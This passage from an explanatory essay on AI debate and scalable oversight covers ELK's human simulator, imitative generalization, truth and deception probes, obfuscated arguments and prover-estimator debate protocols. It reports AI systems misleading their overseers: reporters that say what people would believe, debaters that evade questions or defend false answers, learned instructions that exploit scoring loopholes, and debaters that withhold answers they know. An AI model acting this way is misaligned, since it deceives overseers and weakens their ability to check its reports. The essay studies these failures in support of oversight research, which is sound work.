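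Other proposals try to make the human simulator score worse. One is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this fails. The reporter can use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video and describe it, which makes its answers more varied but no more truthful.

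Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any coherent case in which it would fail, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### Writing down what the model has learned

In the dispute over energy and forces, the debaters could not argue from past problems because they had not kept the tally. Christiano proposed going through the data once and writing down its lessons in a form that people can use in every later debate. He called this learning the prior, and it later became known as imitative generalization. Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. Suppose some labelled photographs show dogs of various breeds, and every husky in them stands on snow. The people doing the labelling know what dogs are but have never heard of a husky.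 An ordinary image classifier might learn to label any picture with many white pixels a husky, and it would then fail on a husky standing on grass.

Imitative generalization searches for a set of written instructions, z, instead. People make two judgments about each candidate: how plausible the instructions are in themselves, P(z), and how likely each known label y is for its photograph x if the instructions are right, P(y | x, z). Because people could never judge every candidate, other models learn to imitate their judgments. The search looks for the z that maximizes

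log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. People then use the winning instructions to label the new photographs, and a final model learns from those labels.

Suppose people find "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" 50 times as plausible as "a husky is a picture with a lot of snow". If both rules fit the labels equally well, the first rule wins. But if the snow rule explained the labels of just three photographs ten times better each, it would fit the data 1,000 times better overall, which would outweigh the factor of 50. Human judgment about plausibility therefore decides only between rules that fit the data about equally well.

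The method assumes that people have a sound sense of what is plausible, that models can accurately imitate human judgments on familiar kinds of question, and that people can read z. The third assumption is the hardest to meet. Barnes doubts that text could efficiently hold everything a vision model knows about images, or help a person understand how proteins fold. She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A blind person could hardly label photographs from instructions about individual pixels, but could label them using parts of a network marked as detecting floppy ears or fluffy coats. Somebody would still have to check the notes. For example, if the part marked "husky" responds to a snow detector but not to ears, tail or coat, a person can see that the note is implausible.

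Barnes told Filan she had no version in mind that seemed likely to work in practice. Christiano and colleagues also object that, even if the search succeeded, the description that best predicts the video from the vault might not include concepts like "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict the video perfectly and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was there.

A more modest, related method works with current models. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* uses GEPA, in which one language model reviews another's attempts and scores, then rewrites the other model's instructions, so whatever the process learns has to appear in those instructions. The researchers chose tasks whose scoring had loopholes, and the improved instructions described how to exploit them in language people could easily understand. According to a summary from the research fellowship programme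 MATS, deleting these descriptions made the model behave better while keeping the legitimate improvements. The result shows that people can inspect and edit some of what a system learns. However, it covers only lessons that fit into written instructions, and the hardest cases for debate involve knowledge that may not fit into words.

### Reading a model's internals

If a model can't put its knowledge into an argument, researchers can try to read that knowledge from the network's internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from that activity, such as whether a statement is true. Irving and colleagues proposed a related change to debate, in which each debater can see the other's internal activity. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover but not necessarily to refute. One debater might know that the other doesn't believe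 its own answer and still be unable to show the judge that the answer is wrong.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*, tested how much a probe adds to reading a model's answer. They asked a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and one change of meaning had made the other half invalid. The model answered "yes" every time. They then trained probes on arguments of some logical forms and tested them on other forms. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe ranked the valid one higher 96% of the time.

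But most of this knowledge could be recovered from the scores that a language model gives every possible next word before it answers. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid, and this margin alone ranked the pairs correctly 89% of the time. When Villuri and colleagues raised the margin required for a "yes", the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to less than one percentage point.

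The researchers also tried a task in which the model had to track an ant's moves across a grid. On long paths that the model could not follow, neither the probe nor the margin did much better than chance. On short paths the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the margin 59%. So a probe can recover an answer that a model has at least partly worked out, but in these tests the model's output scores often worked nearly as well.

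These experiments used questions with known answers, which made it possible to train and grade the probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes carry over reasonably well to new tasks after limited training, but identifies the main challenge as questions whose answers people can't verify. Models trained to withhold information provide a somewhat harder test, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models for this. To check their method, the researchers first reproduced an earlier deception probe on the American model Llama 3.3. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers by mistake, the probe caught 87% of deceptive answers in role-playing scenarios. The researchers know which of these answers are deceptive, so the test still doesn't show whether probes work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

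As in the vault example, a model that predicts people well may represent both what is true and what a person would believe. The two agree on every question that people answer correctly, so a probe trained on those questions could detect either one.

Researchers can also use a model's internals to teach the judge. Barnes reports that a team at OpenAI built a collection of images showing what each part of several vision networks responds to, and that browsing it taught them a lot about telling dog breeds apart. A judge who has learned a concept this way no longer has to trust a probe's answer, but this works only for concepts that people can learn.

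### Accepting an answer on the source's record

People often believe experts whose reasoning they can't follow, because those experts have been right before, and a judge could do the same. If Alice had named the right well in many past outbreaks, the town clerk would have a reason to accept "east" without understanding why she thinks so, and Alice would find it easier to defend the answer she believes.

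A source that is wrong at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of answering 300 independent questions without a mistake. Three hundred correct answers in a row are therefore good evidence of an error rate below 1%, but only for questions like the ones already checked. Similarly, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that when a method sets its standards using past labelled cases, its guarantees depend on how well those cases represent the new ones.

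Their own method checks the claim at hand and needs no record. A person asks a model for details of its argument, checks them, and accepts the claim once enough checks pass. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a faulty schedule has at least a 1% chance of failing.

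More checks catch more false claims, but they give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If someone does each check correctly 95% of the time and rejects the claim if any check fails, a true claim might survive 20 checks only about 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. The answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

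The organizer doesn't need to understand how the model drew up the schedule. But the claim must have parts that someone can check, which rules out the hidden coin and many judgments based on experience. A record of past answers can support such judgments if the source is as reliable on questions nobody can check as on those people have checked. The human simulator doesn't meet this condition, because it answers correctly whenever people can and misleads them only on questions beyond their knowledge.

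## True answers lost in long arguments

Sometimes a debater could turn what it knows into an argument that a judge can follow step by step, but the argument has too many steps for anyone to search for mistakes. A debater may then know that its opponent's conclusion is false and still lose because it can't say which step fails. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem when they held debates between people.

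### The physics debates

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it before a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. Some debaters were on the research team and others were paid contractors. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

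In the first format, debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, and workers from an online marketplace judged the transcripts. Many workers rushed, so the team brought in capable, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. The debater with the wrong answer would ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

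The team then had each debater support an answer with two to four short claims and allowed objections to the other's claims. The debate moved to one disputed claim, which the debaters broke down in the same way, and whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the debate. This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguous words. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the trapped air, an increase would cause a spill, but there is no increase. To stop debaters from switching between meanings, the team let them question earlier copies of their opponents.

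Barnes once argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that one jet goes farther. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw, so the wrong answer could survive.

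By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano regarded this problem as the main obstacle to debate. They had improved the judging by accepting only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected careful non-experts. The better judges did not help with this problem. As far as the researchers could tell, every physics question they studied allowed an argument for the wrong answer that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

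### Why true and false arguments look alike

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is false but neither knows which steps are wrong. The mistake lies in a few of its very many steps, so the opponent can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A debater with a true conclusion can end up in the same position, because the honest argument may also be long, and a mistake in any one of its many steps might invalidate it. A dishonest opponent can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere, without saying where. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is sound, and another who says it is flawed but cannot point to the flaw. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is dishonest.

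Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the physics puzzles. Each had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument written. At the points where the debaters finally disagreed, the largest gap was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Such small differences matter in a long argument. If a conclusion needs 30 independent steps, 99% confidence in each step gives 74% confidence in the conclusion, while 96% gives only 29%. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect such precise judgments.

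An honest argument often differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, because an expert who relied on intuition has to replace it with explicit steps. False arguments differ from that reasoning too, so a judge can't reliably spot them by looking for the difference.

The researchers illustrate the near symmetry with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime, and the test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows she is wrong, because he has run the test and can prove that the test works. But he can't say which half of her argument is false without knowing where a factor lies.

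When Alice miscounted the primes up to 16, Bob could count each half himself and choose the one with the mistake, but here he has to guess. Alice can halve the range about a thousand times before reaching a single number. If Bob guesses every time, his chance of reaching a factor is less than one in 10<sup>300</sup>. Alice can also answer Bob's proof the way he answered hers, by saying that some step in it must be wrong, since her own argument is good, but that she does not know which.

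Barnes and Christiano do not think that this case would defeat a debate. The two arguments look different, and Bob might persuade the judge that people find mistakes in proofs about prime tests far more easily than they find factors of huge numbers. Failure to find a mistake would then support his argument but not hers. The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments.

The example also requires factoring to be hard, and in 2026 factoring became easier. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit numbers, but that numbers of 2,048 bits or more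 remained secure. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on December 1, and estimates that factoring it with the best published method would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record. An AI laboratory is rumoured to have a much faster method, but *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (America 2.0, 2026) found no published method or demonstration at the end of November. Bob therefore still cannot find the factor. If someone did learn to factor such numbers quickly, any search that is too hard for both debaters could replace factoring in Barnes and Christiano's example.

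### What debaters with limited computing power can show

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues extended debate to a still larger class of problems under the same assumption. They never expected to have such debaters, but they hoped that a trained model could use shortcuts to go straight to the decisive step of an argument far too large to write out. After the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano called this hope overly optimistic.

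They concluded that if the debaters' computing time is limited to a polynomial in the length of the question, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin gives Arthur one written argument, and Arthur checks it, flipping coins if he likes to decide what to check. A yes-or-no problem belongs to MA if the length of the argument and the time Arthur needs both grow polynomially, and two conditions hold:

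- If the answer is yes, Merlin can write an argument that Arthur accepts with a probability above 2/3.
- If the answer is no, Arthur accepts any argument Merlin might write with a probability below 1/3.

Without the coin flips, this is essentially the class NP, which a judge can handle with a single adviser and no debate. The limit therefore removes most of what debate seemed to add in theory. Debaters with limited computing power can win trust only for an argument they could have written out in full. Barnes and Christiano note that a model trained to imitate a human checker could simply read every step of such an argument.

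A judge can also trust a long argument if it would take many mistakes to make the conclusion false, because random checks will probably find one of them. Suppose an argument has a million steps. If a single wrong step can make the conclusion false, 1,000 random checks have a 0.1% chance of finding that step. If the conclusion can be false only if at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, 44 random checks will find a mistake at least 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is short enough or robust enough for a judge to check.

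### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept the limit on the debaters and ask how much human judgment is needed within it. They state what a debate must achieve as two requirements:

- Completeness: if a claim is true, an honest Alice can get the judge to accept it with a probability of at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
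- Soundness: if a claim is false, an honest Bob can keep the probability that the judge accepts it down to at most *s*, whatever Alice does.

The threshold *c* must be above one half and *s* below it. The main theorem uses 3/5 for *c* and 2/5 for *s*. Repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable. If the correct side has a 3/5 chance of winning each debate, it wins the majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time.

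*Debate is efficient with your time* later analysed this procedure, in which Bob points the judge to one step of Alice's written work. The 2023 result concerns the debaters' effort rather than how much the judge reads. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Bob does not have to guess where a mistake lies, because he can work through Alice's complete argument.

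The theorem also covers steps on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of all studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its method. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects. The judge then asks a number of people only whether that study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4.

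Small errors in many such probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If every probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of the conclusion can change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with the square of K but not with the length of the task. The published protocol is still impractical, because its constants would require tens of millions of judgments even with K equal to 1.

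The main difficulty is writing out the argument. A follow-up essay, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, considers a model that has learned from its training data quick ways to solve a problem. The model's solution might be short, but a version that people could check at every step might be as long as the training data. In that case Alice cannot write out the checkable version, so the guarantee is of no use.

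Debaters can shorten an argument by writing out only the parts they dispute, but this brings back obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice's own solution has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a million steps. If Alice writes her own 1,000 steps and explains only the one Bob picks, she writes 2,000. But Bob must pick from steps that he may be unable to check, as in the argument about the factors of RSA-2048.

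The essay explores one way out, in which Bob multiplies two primes of his choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy says there is no such factor, Bob can produce one and show that Alice claims to know things she doesn't. Bob must be able to create problems of the same kind whose answers he knows, which is easy for factoring but not for every hard problem. In the discussion that followed, a reader pointed out that the copy could reply that it does not know. To hold that reply against Alice, the judge would need a reason to think the two problems are equally hard, and the researchers did not know how to provide one.

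### Estimating where the mistake might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier task. He no longer has to say which of Alice's subclaims is false. He says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show that his numbers are wrong. The researchers first published the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in one of its main definitions. A debate on a yes-or-no question runs as follows:

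1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward in proportion to the probability Bob gave her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims, from which an agreed rule derives the answer.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of answers to the subclaims is.
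4. The rule turns Bob's new figures into a probability for the original claim. If it differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. When the subclaims are simple enough, Alice names a direction once more and the judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true. She gains or loses the difference between this verdict and Bob's probability.

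Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In step 4 the protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's figures, but the average result is the same. Each round's reward counts more than the last, and the judge's verdict counts most.

Suppose again that Alice claims RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one does, and both debaters consider each range equally likely to be the one. Bob gives her claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1% chance of being false. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. For simplicity, suppose the judge can check a single range. Alice picks one and says that Bob's 99% probability that its subclaim is true is too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her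 average gain is zero. If Bob had been required to identify the false subclaim, Alice would have won 99 times out of 100.

### Why a true answer needs a stable argument

Bob can use the same numbers against a true claim. Suppose Alice's conclusion is correct but depends on 100 steps, all of which must hold, and she knows that they do. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero and again says that one step is false, with a 1% chance for each. Alice picks a step and the judge confirms it, but she gains only 0.01, so Bob is barely penalized for completely denying a true conclusion.

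Bob loses much more by denying a conclusion that has more supporting evidence than it needs. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so if Bob spreads his doubts evenly, he has to give each of the 66 a 26% chance of being wrong. When the judge confirms one of them, Alice gains 0.26.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the difference as a number, ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε, no matter how the errors are related. The value of ρ is about 4 for the drug studies and 100 for the 100 steps that must all hold.

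The rules set ρ in advance, and each round's rewards have ρ times the weight of the previous round's. With ρ set to 4 and one breakdown into subclaims, the opening reward has a weight of 1/16, the comparison in step 4 has 1/4, and the verdict has 1. If Bob accepts the claim about the drug, Alice earns 1/16, or about 0.06. If he denies it, she earns 0.26 if he then doubts the studies, or 0.25 for the contradiction if he accepts them. Bob therefore does best by accepting the true claim. In the argument with 100 steps, he does better by denying it, because a denial holds Alice's reward to 0.01 or less.

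Setting ρ to 100 would allow that argument, but it would also shrink the opening reward to 1/10,000. The difference in reward between a true and a false answer would then be so small that training might require an enormous number of debates to detect it.

The theorem has a completeness half and a soundness half, and they make different demands. For completeness, Alice must know the answers to all her subclaims and have a ρ-stable argument. She can then earn at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average, where d is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. For soundness, no stability is necessary. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below this bound:

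(share of her answers that are correct) × 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

where η is an error that can be as small as one likes if Bob has enough computing power. If all her answers are false, she earns at most η.

The protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice knows a true answer but has only fragile arguments for it, she can't count on a reward for giving it, and she can't get one by defending a false answer either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deliberately designed the protocol this way because it can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments.

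The rule also affects which arguments a debater learns to make. Alice needs only one stable argument, even if all the others she could give are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a computer program. A reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can say which parts are likely to contain one. The system would have to supply enough tests that the change still looks sound even if the reviewer doubts any one of them.

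The soundness result holds only on average over many questions, so a particular false answer could still do well. It also shows that a suitable Bob exists without showing how to train one. The proof builds him by correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could detect an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so Alice would have to split a long list over several rounds.

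### Objecting to a fragile argument

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that removes several of these weaknesses. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one until the judge can decide.

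In the example of the 99 studies, if Alice says that 66 support her claim and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must not support it. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of finding a false subclaim, even if he knows nothing about the studies. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single false subclaim would make her conclusion wrong, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to 2%. The protocol lets him reject such an argument without checking any study.

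Alice may have to break her claim down several times. If she does so d times with arguments of sensitivity ρ, each debate has a probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> of exposing a false answer. With ρ equal to 4 and three breakdowns, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates give a 99% chance of exposing a false answer. If each breakdown has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging almost a million subclaims. If Alice gives the true answer and has a stable argument, she never loses.

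This guarantee holds for every question, and Bob's method does not depend on how Alice behaves. He needs to know how her argument fits together, but not which parts of it are true. Telling the truth is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

The new protocol handles exactly the same questions as prover-estimator debate, and Li and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumptions, no protocol could do much better. If ρ is the lowest sensitivity that any argument for an answer can achieve, every protocol needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> human judgments to find a false subclaim reliably. Alice's true conclusion with 100 necessary steps therefore takes many human judgments to verify under any such protocol.

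The proof treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions but that nobody can look inside. Known methods for checking computations get around such limits by using the structure of the program they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment. They see more hope in using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

According to Li and colleagues, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents a method in which a single AI system, with no opponent, proves its answer to a judge. One version works when the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments were wrong, which is a special case of the same stability condition. The other requires the judgments to follow a simple algebraic pattern.

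### How much the theorems settle

When prover-estimator debate first appeared, some researchers objected that it doesn't solve the problem raised by the physics debates, which is how to tell a long true argument from a long false one. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting both. The newer protocols define more precisely which arguments a judge has to reject and make the rest easier to check, but they don't help a debater that has a true answer and only a fragile argument for it.

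How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs are among the least stable, because one wrong step usually makes the whole proof fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would work well if every question could be split neatly into these two kinds of claim, but they call that an optimistic hope. The caffeine review, for example, has a statistical calculation that software can check and many judgments about individual studies that people can debate. The physics arguments were harder to split because they were long chains of reasoning in ordinary language.

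The theorems also assume that the judge's final decisions are correct. In the example with three breakdowns, a false answer may lose as few as 1 debate in 64. If the judge decides one subclaim in a hundred wrongly, a debater with a true answer loses 1% of debates, while one with a false answer might lose only about 2.5%. A rule that rejects any answer after one loss in 300 debates would then reject a true answer 95% of the time. The judge could allow a few losses and hold more debates, but this helps only if the mistakes are random. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim, holding more debates will only repeat the mistake.

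## Hedging, admitting ignorance and how claims are scored

A debater with a true answer but only a fragile argument for it may do better to give no answer. In 2018, Irving and colleagues did not expect debate to solve every problem, because sometimes the debaters will not know the answer and sometimes the argument will take too long. Debaters forced to answer such questions might give wrong answers that nobody could tell from right ones. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater also wins the argument that ignorance is justified.

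Without that condition, a debater could safely plead ignorance on every question. In the debate about where to go on vacation, Alice might say that nobody can answer with confidence because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. She can defend this plea by answering each advantage of Bali that Bob names with an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't weigh against it. Bob defeats the plea only if he names an advantage she can't answer in this way.

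A clearer case is a debate about which side wins a board game with best play, where the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will go on for too long to tell. The debaters then play it, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice's claim fails. If he doesn't, she has shown that the result depends on moves beyond the debate's limit. It would not be enough for her to show that long games exist. In Go, for example, researchers have constructed artificial games that last more than 10<sup>47</sup> moves, but these don't matter to good players, and professional games very rarely last more than 400.

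Irving and colleagues also give a small example in which two players take turns moving through a tree of positions that ends in numbers, with one player wanting a high number and the other a low one. The debaters argue over whether the low player can hold the result to 4 or less, and they may play only two moves, although some lines of play are longer. In one version, the low player can always finish at a 4 or a 2 within two moves, so a plea of ignorance fails. In the other, the high player's opening move forces the low player either to finish at 10, which loses the argument, or to continue past the two-move limit, so the plea succeeds. Yet perfect players know that best play in this version leads to 5. Their plea correctly describes what two moves can show, but an overseer would be wrong to conclude from it that the debaters did not know the answer.

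### Giving up an answer one believes

If debaters can nearly always win by arguing that nobody can be certain of anything, debate is useless. Overseers would notice this, because they can count how often debaters make that argument. They may not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice should admit she doesn't know but gives an answer anyway, and Bob can't win by pointing out her ignorance. Her answer then looks like any other winning answer. This failure is also more dangerous. Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance acceptable but thought that successful lies could be disastrous.

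We can't tell from the number of pleas how many came from debaters that had a good answer and withheld it. To see why a debater might do this, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a plea of ignorance that the judge accepts 0. Alice is 95% sure of her answer but expects it to win only 40% of the time. If she gives it, she scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 on average, so pleading ignorance is better for her. If a rejected plea counts as a loss, pleading ignorance is still better as long as the judge accepts such pleas more than 80% of the time.

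Her 95% confidence does not affect the calculation. If she were only 30% sure of an answer that would win 70% of the time, she would give it and earn 0.4 on average. The same payoffs therefore lead her to claim too little when she is 95% sure and too much when she is 30% sure.

Trainers can change how cautious debaters are by changing the penalty for losing. If the judge always accepts a plea of ignorance, a debater facing a penalty of 1 does better to answer when its chance of winning is above one half. The threshold rises to three quarters with a penalty of 3 and nine tenths with a penalty of 9. With a competent judge, a heavier penalty should mean fewer wrong answers. But the overseer also loses more of the answers that a debater knows and can't defend.

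### Scoring stated probabilities

A debater can say how likely a claim is to be true instead of either giving an answer or admitting ignorance. Barnes and Christiano noticed that this encourages exaggeration if the judge only picks a winner. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. The second debater looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, and so wins 98% of the time.

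Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating its real probability for whatever event the rule scores. One such rule gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0, for having been certain and right. For the claim with a 98% chance of being true, the scores are:

| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Average score |
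|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The exaggerator still does slightly better 98% of the time but now loses far more in the remaining 2%. In general, if the real probability is q and a debater states r, the average score is

q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r),

which is highest when r equals q. To keep the game zero-sum, each debater can receive its own score minus its opponent's. The exaggerator then loses about 0.086 per claim on average. Barnes and Christiano describe this difference informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other, and they would train debaters to maximise it instead of their chance of winning.

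Proper scoring rules differ in how severely they penalize exaggeration. The Brier score is minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Under this rule, a debater who says 99.99% when the true probability is 98% scores only about 0.0004 worse on average than one who says 98%, on a scale from −1 to 0. Training might not pick up such a small difference, which matters in a long argument where a single false step makes the whole argument fail. The logarithmic score can be too severe. A debater who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, so trainers would have to limit how extreme a stated probability can be.

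Debaters must also be able to say how their doubts are related. Suppose Bob argues that A and B are both true and that together they refute Alice's answer. Alice is sure that at least one of them is false but does not know which. If she gives each a probability of 50%, a judge who treats them as independent will infer a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have her assess each of Bob's claims assuming his earlier ones are true. She gives A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of 0% if A is true, so the probability that both are true is 0%.

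### Forecasts of the verdict

Applying any of these scoring rules requires knowing what happened. A weather forecaster's score, for example, depends on whether it rains. When nobody can check the answer to a debate question, claims can only be scored against the judge's verdict, so the best report is the probability of that verdict.

Suppose Alice is 95% sure of her answer and expects the judge to agree with it 60% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting 0.95 gives her an expected score of 0.6 ln 0.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05, or about −1.23. Reporting 0.6 gives her about −0.67. If she is instead 30% sure of an answer that she expects the judge to accept 90% of the time, her best report is 0.9. The reports of 0.6 and 0.9 are sincere forecasts of the verdict, but they mislead anyone who reads them as the probability that the answer is true.

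A judge who makes occasional mistakes causes some hedging, even if the judge is unbiased. If one verdict in 20 is wrong at random, a debater whose real probability is 98% does best to report 93.2%. An overseer who knows the error rate can recover the original figure. But if the mistakes come from the judge's prejudices, the overseer would need to know which answers those prejudices affect, and by how much.

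Alice could state both her forecast of the verdict and her own belief. But only the forecast would affect her score, so training would give her no reason to state the belief accurately. Trainers could score stated beliefs on questions whose answers they know and hope that sincerity carries over to other questions. But the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, would score just as well on the questions that people can answer.

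The remedy is therefore most useful for small claims that the judge can be trusted to decide, like the final subclaims in the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In that debate, Alice can gain whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low. By contrast, Irving and colleagues suggested a rule that lets opponents attack overstated points but not understated ones. A debater could then avoid attack by calling every point weak, although its points would do less to persuade the judge.

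Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models on a version of prover-estimator debate. The questions were about long passages of text, and both debaters started from a 1-billion-parameter model. Larger models stood in for the judge and voted on the final subclaims. The estimator was trained using the Brier score, but its probabilities did not reliably improve over up to 100 rounds of training, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate between 3-billion-parameter models, the estimator put every subclaim near 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

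A report of 50% always earns a Brier score of −0.25, and a model that can't tell true subclaims from false ones can do no better on average. The estimator's caution therefore probably came from ignorance rather than strategy. The subclaims also often drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the larger models' votes were noisy. Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory need not lead to good play in training, and they don't think scale alone explains the failure. But their largest model had 8 billion parameters and trained for only 120 rounds, so the experiment can't separate a problem with the incentives from a lack of ability.

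### Vague answers and shifting definitions

A claim cannot be scored until its meaning is settled, and debaters may try to prevent that. In one of the physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues, a debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The opponent did not want to answer, so they pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

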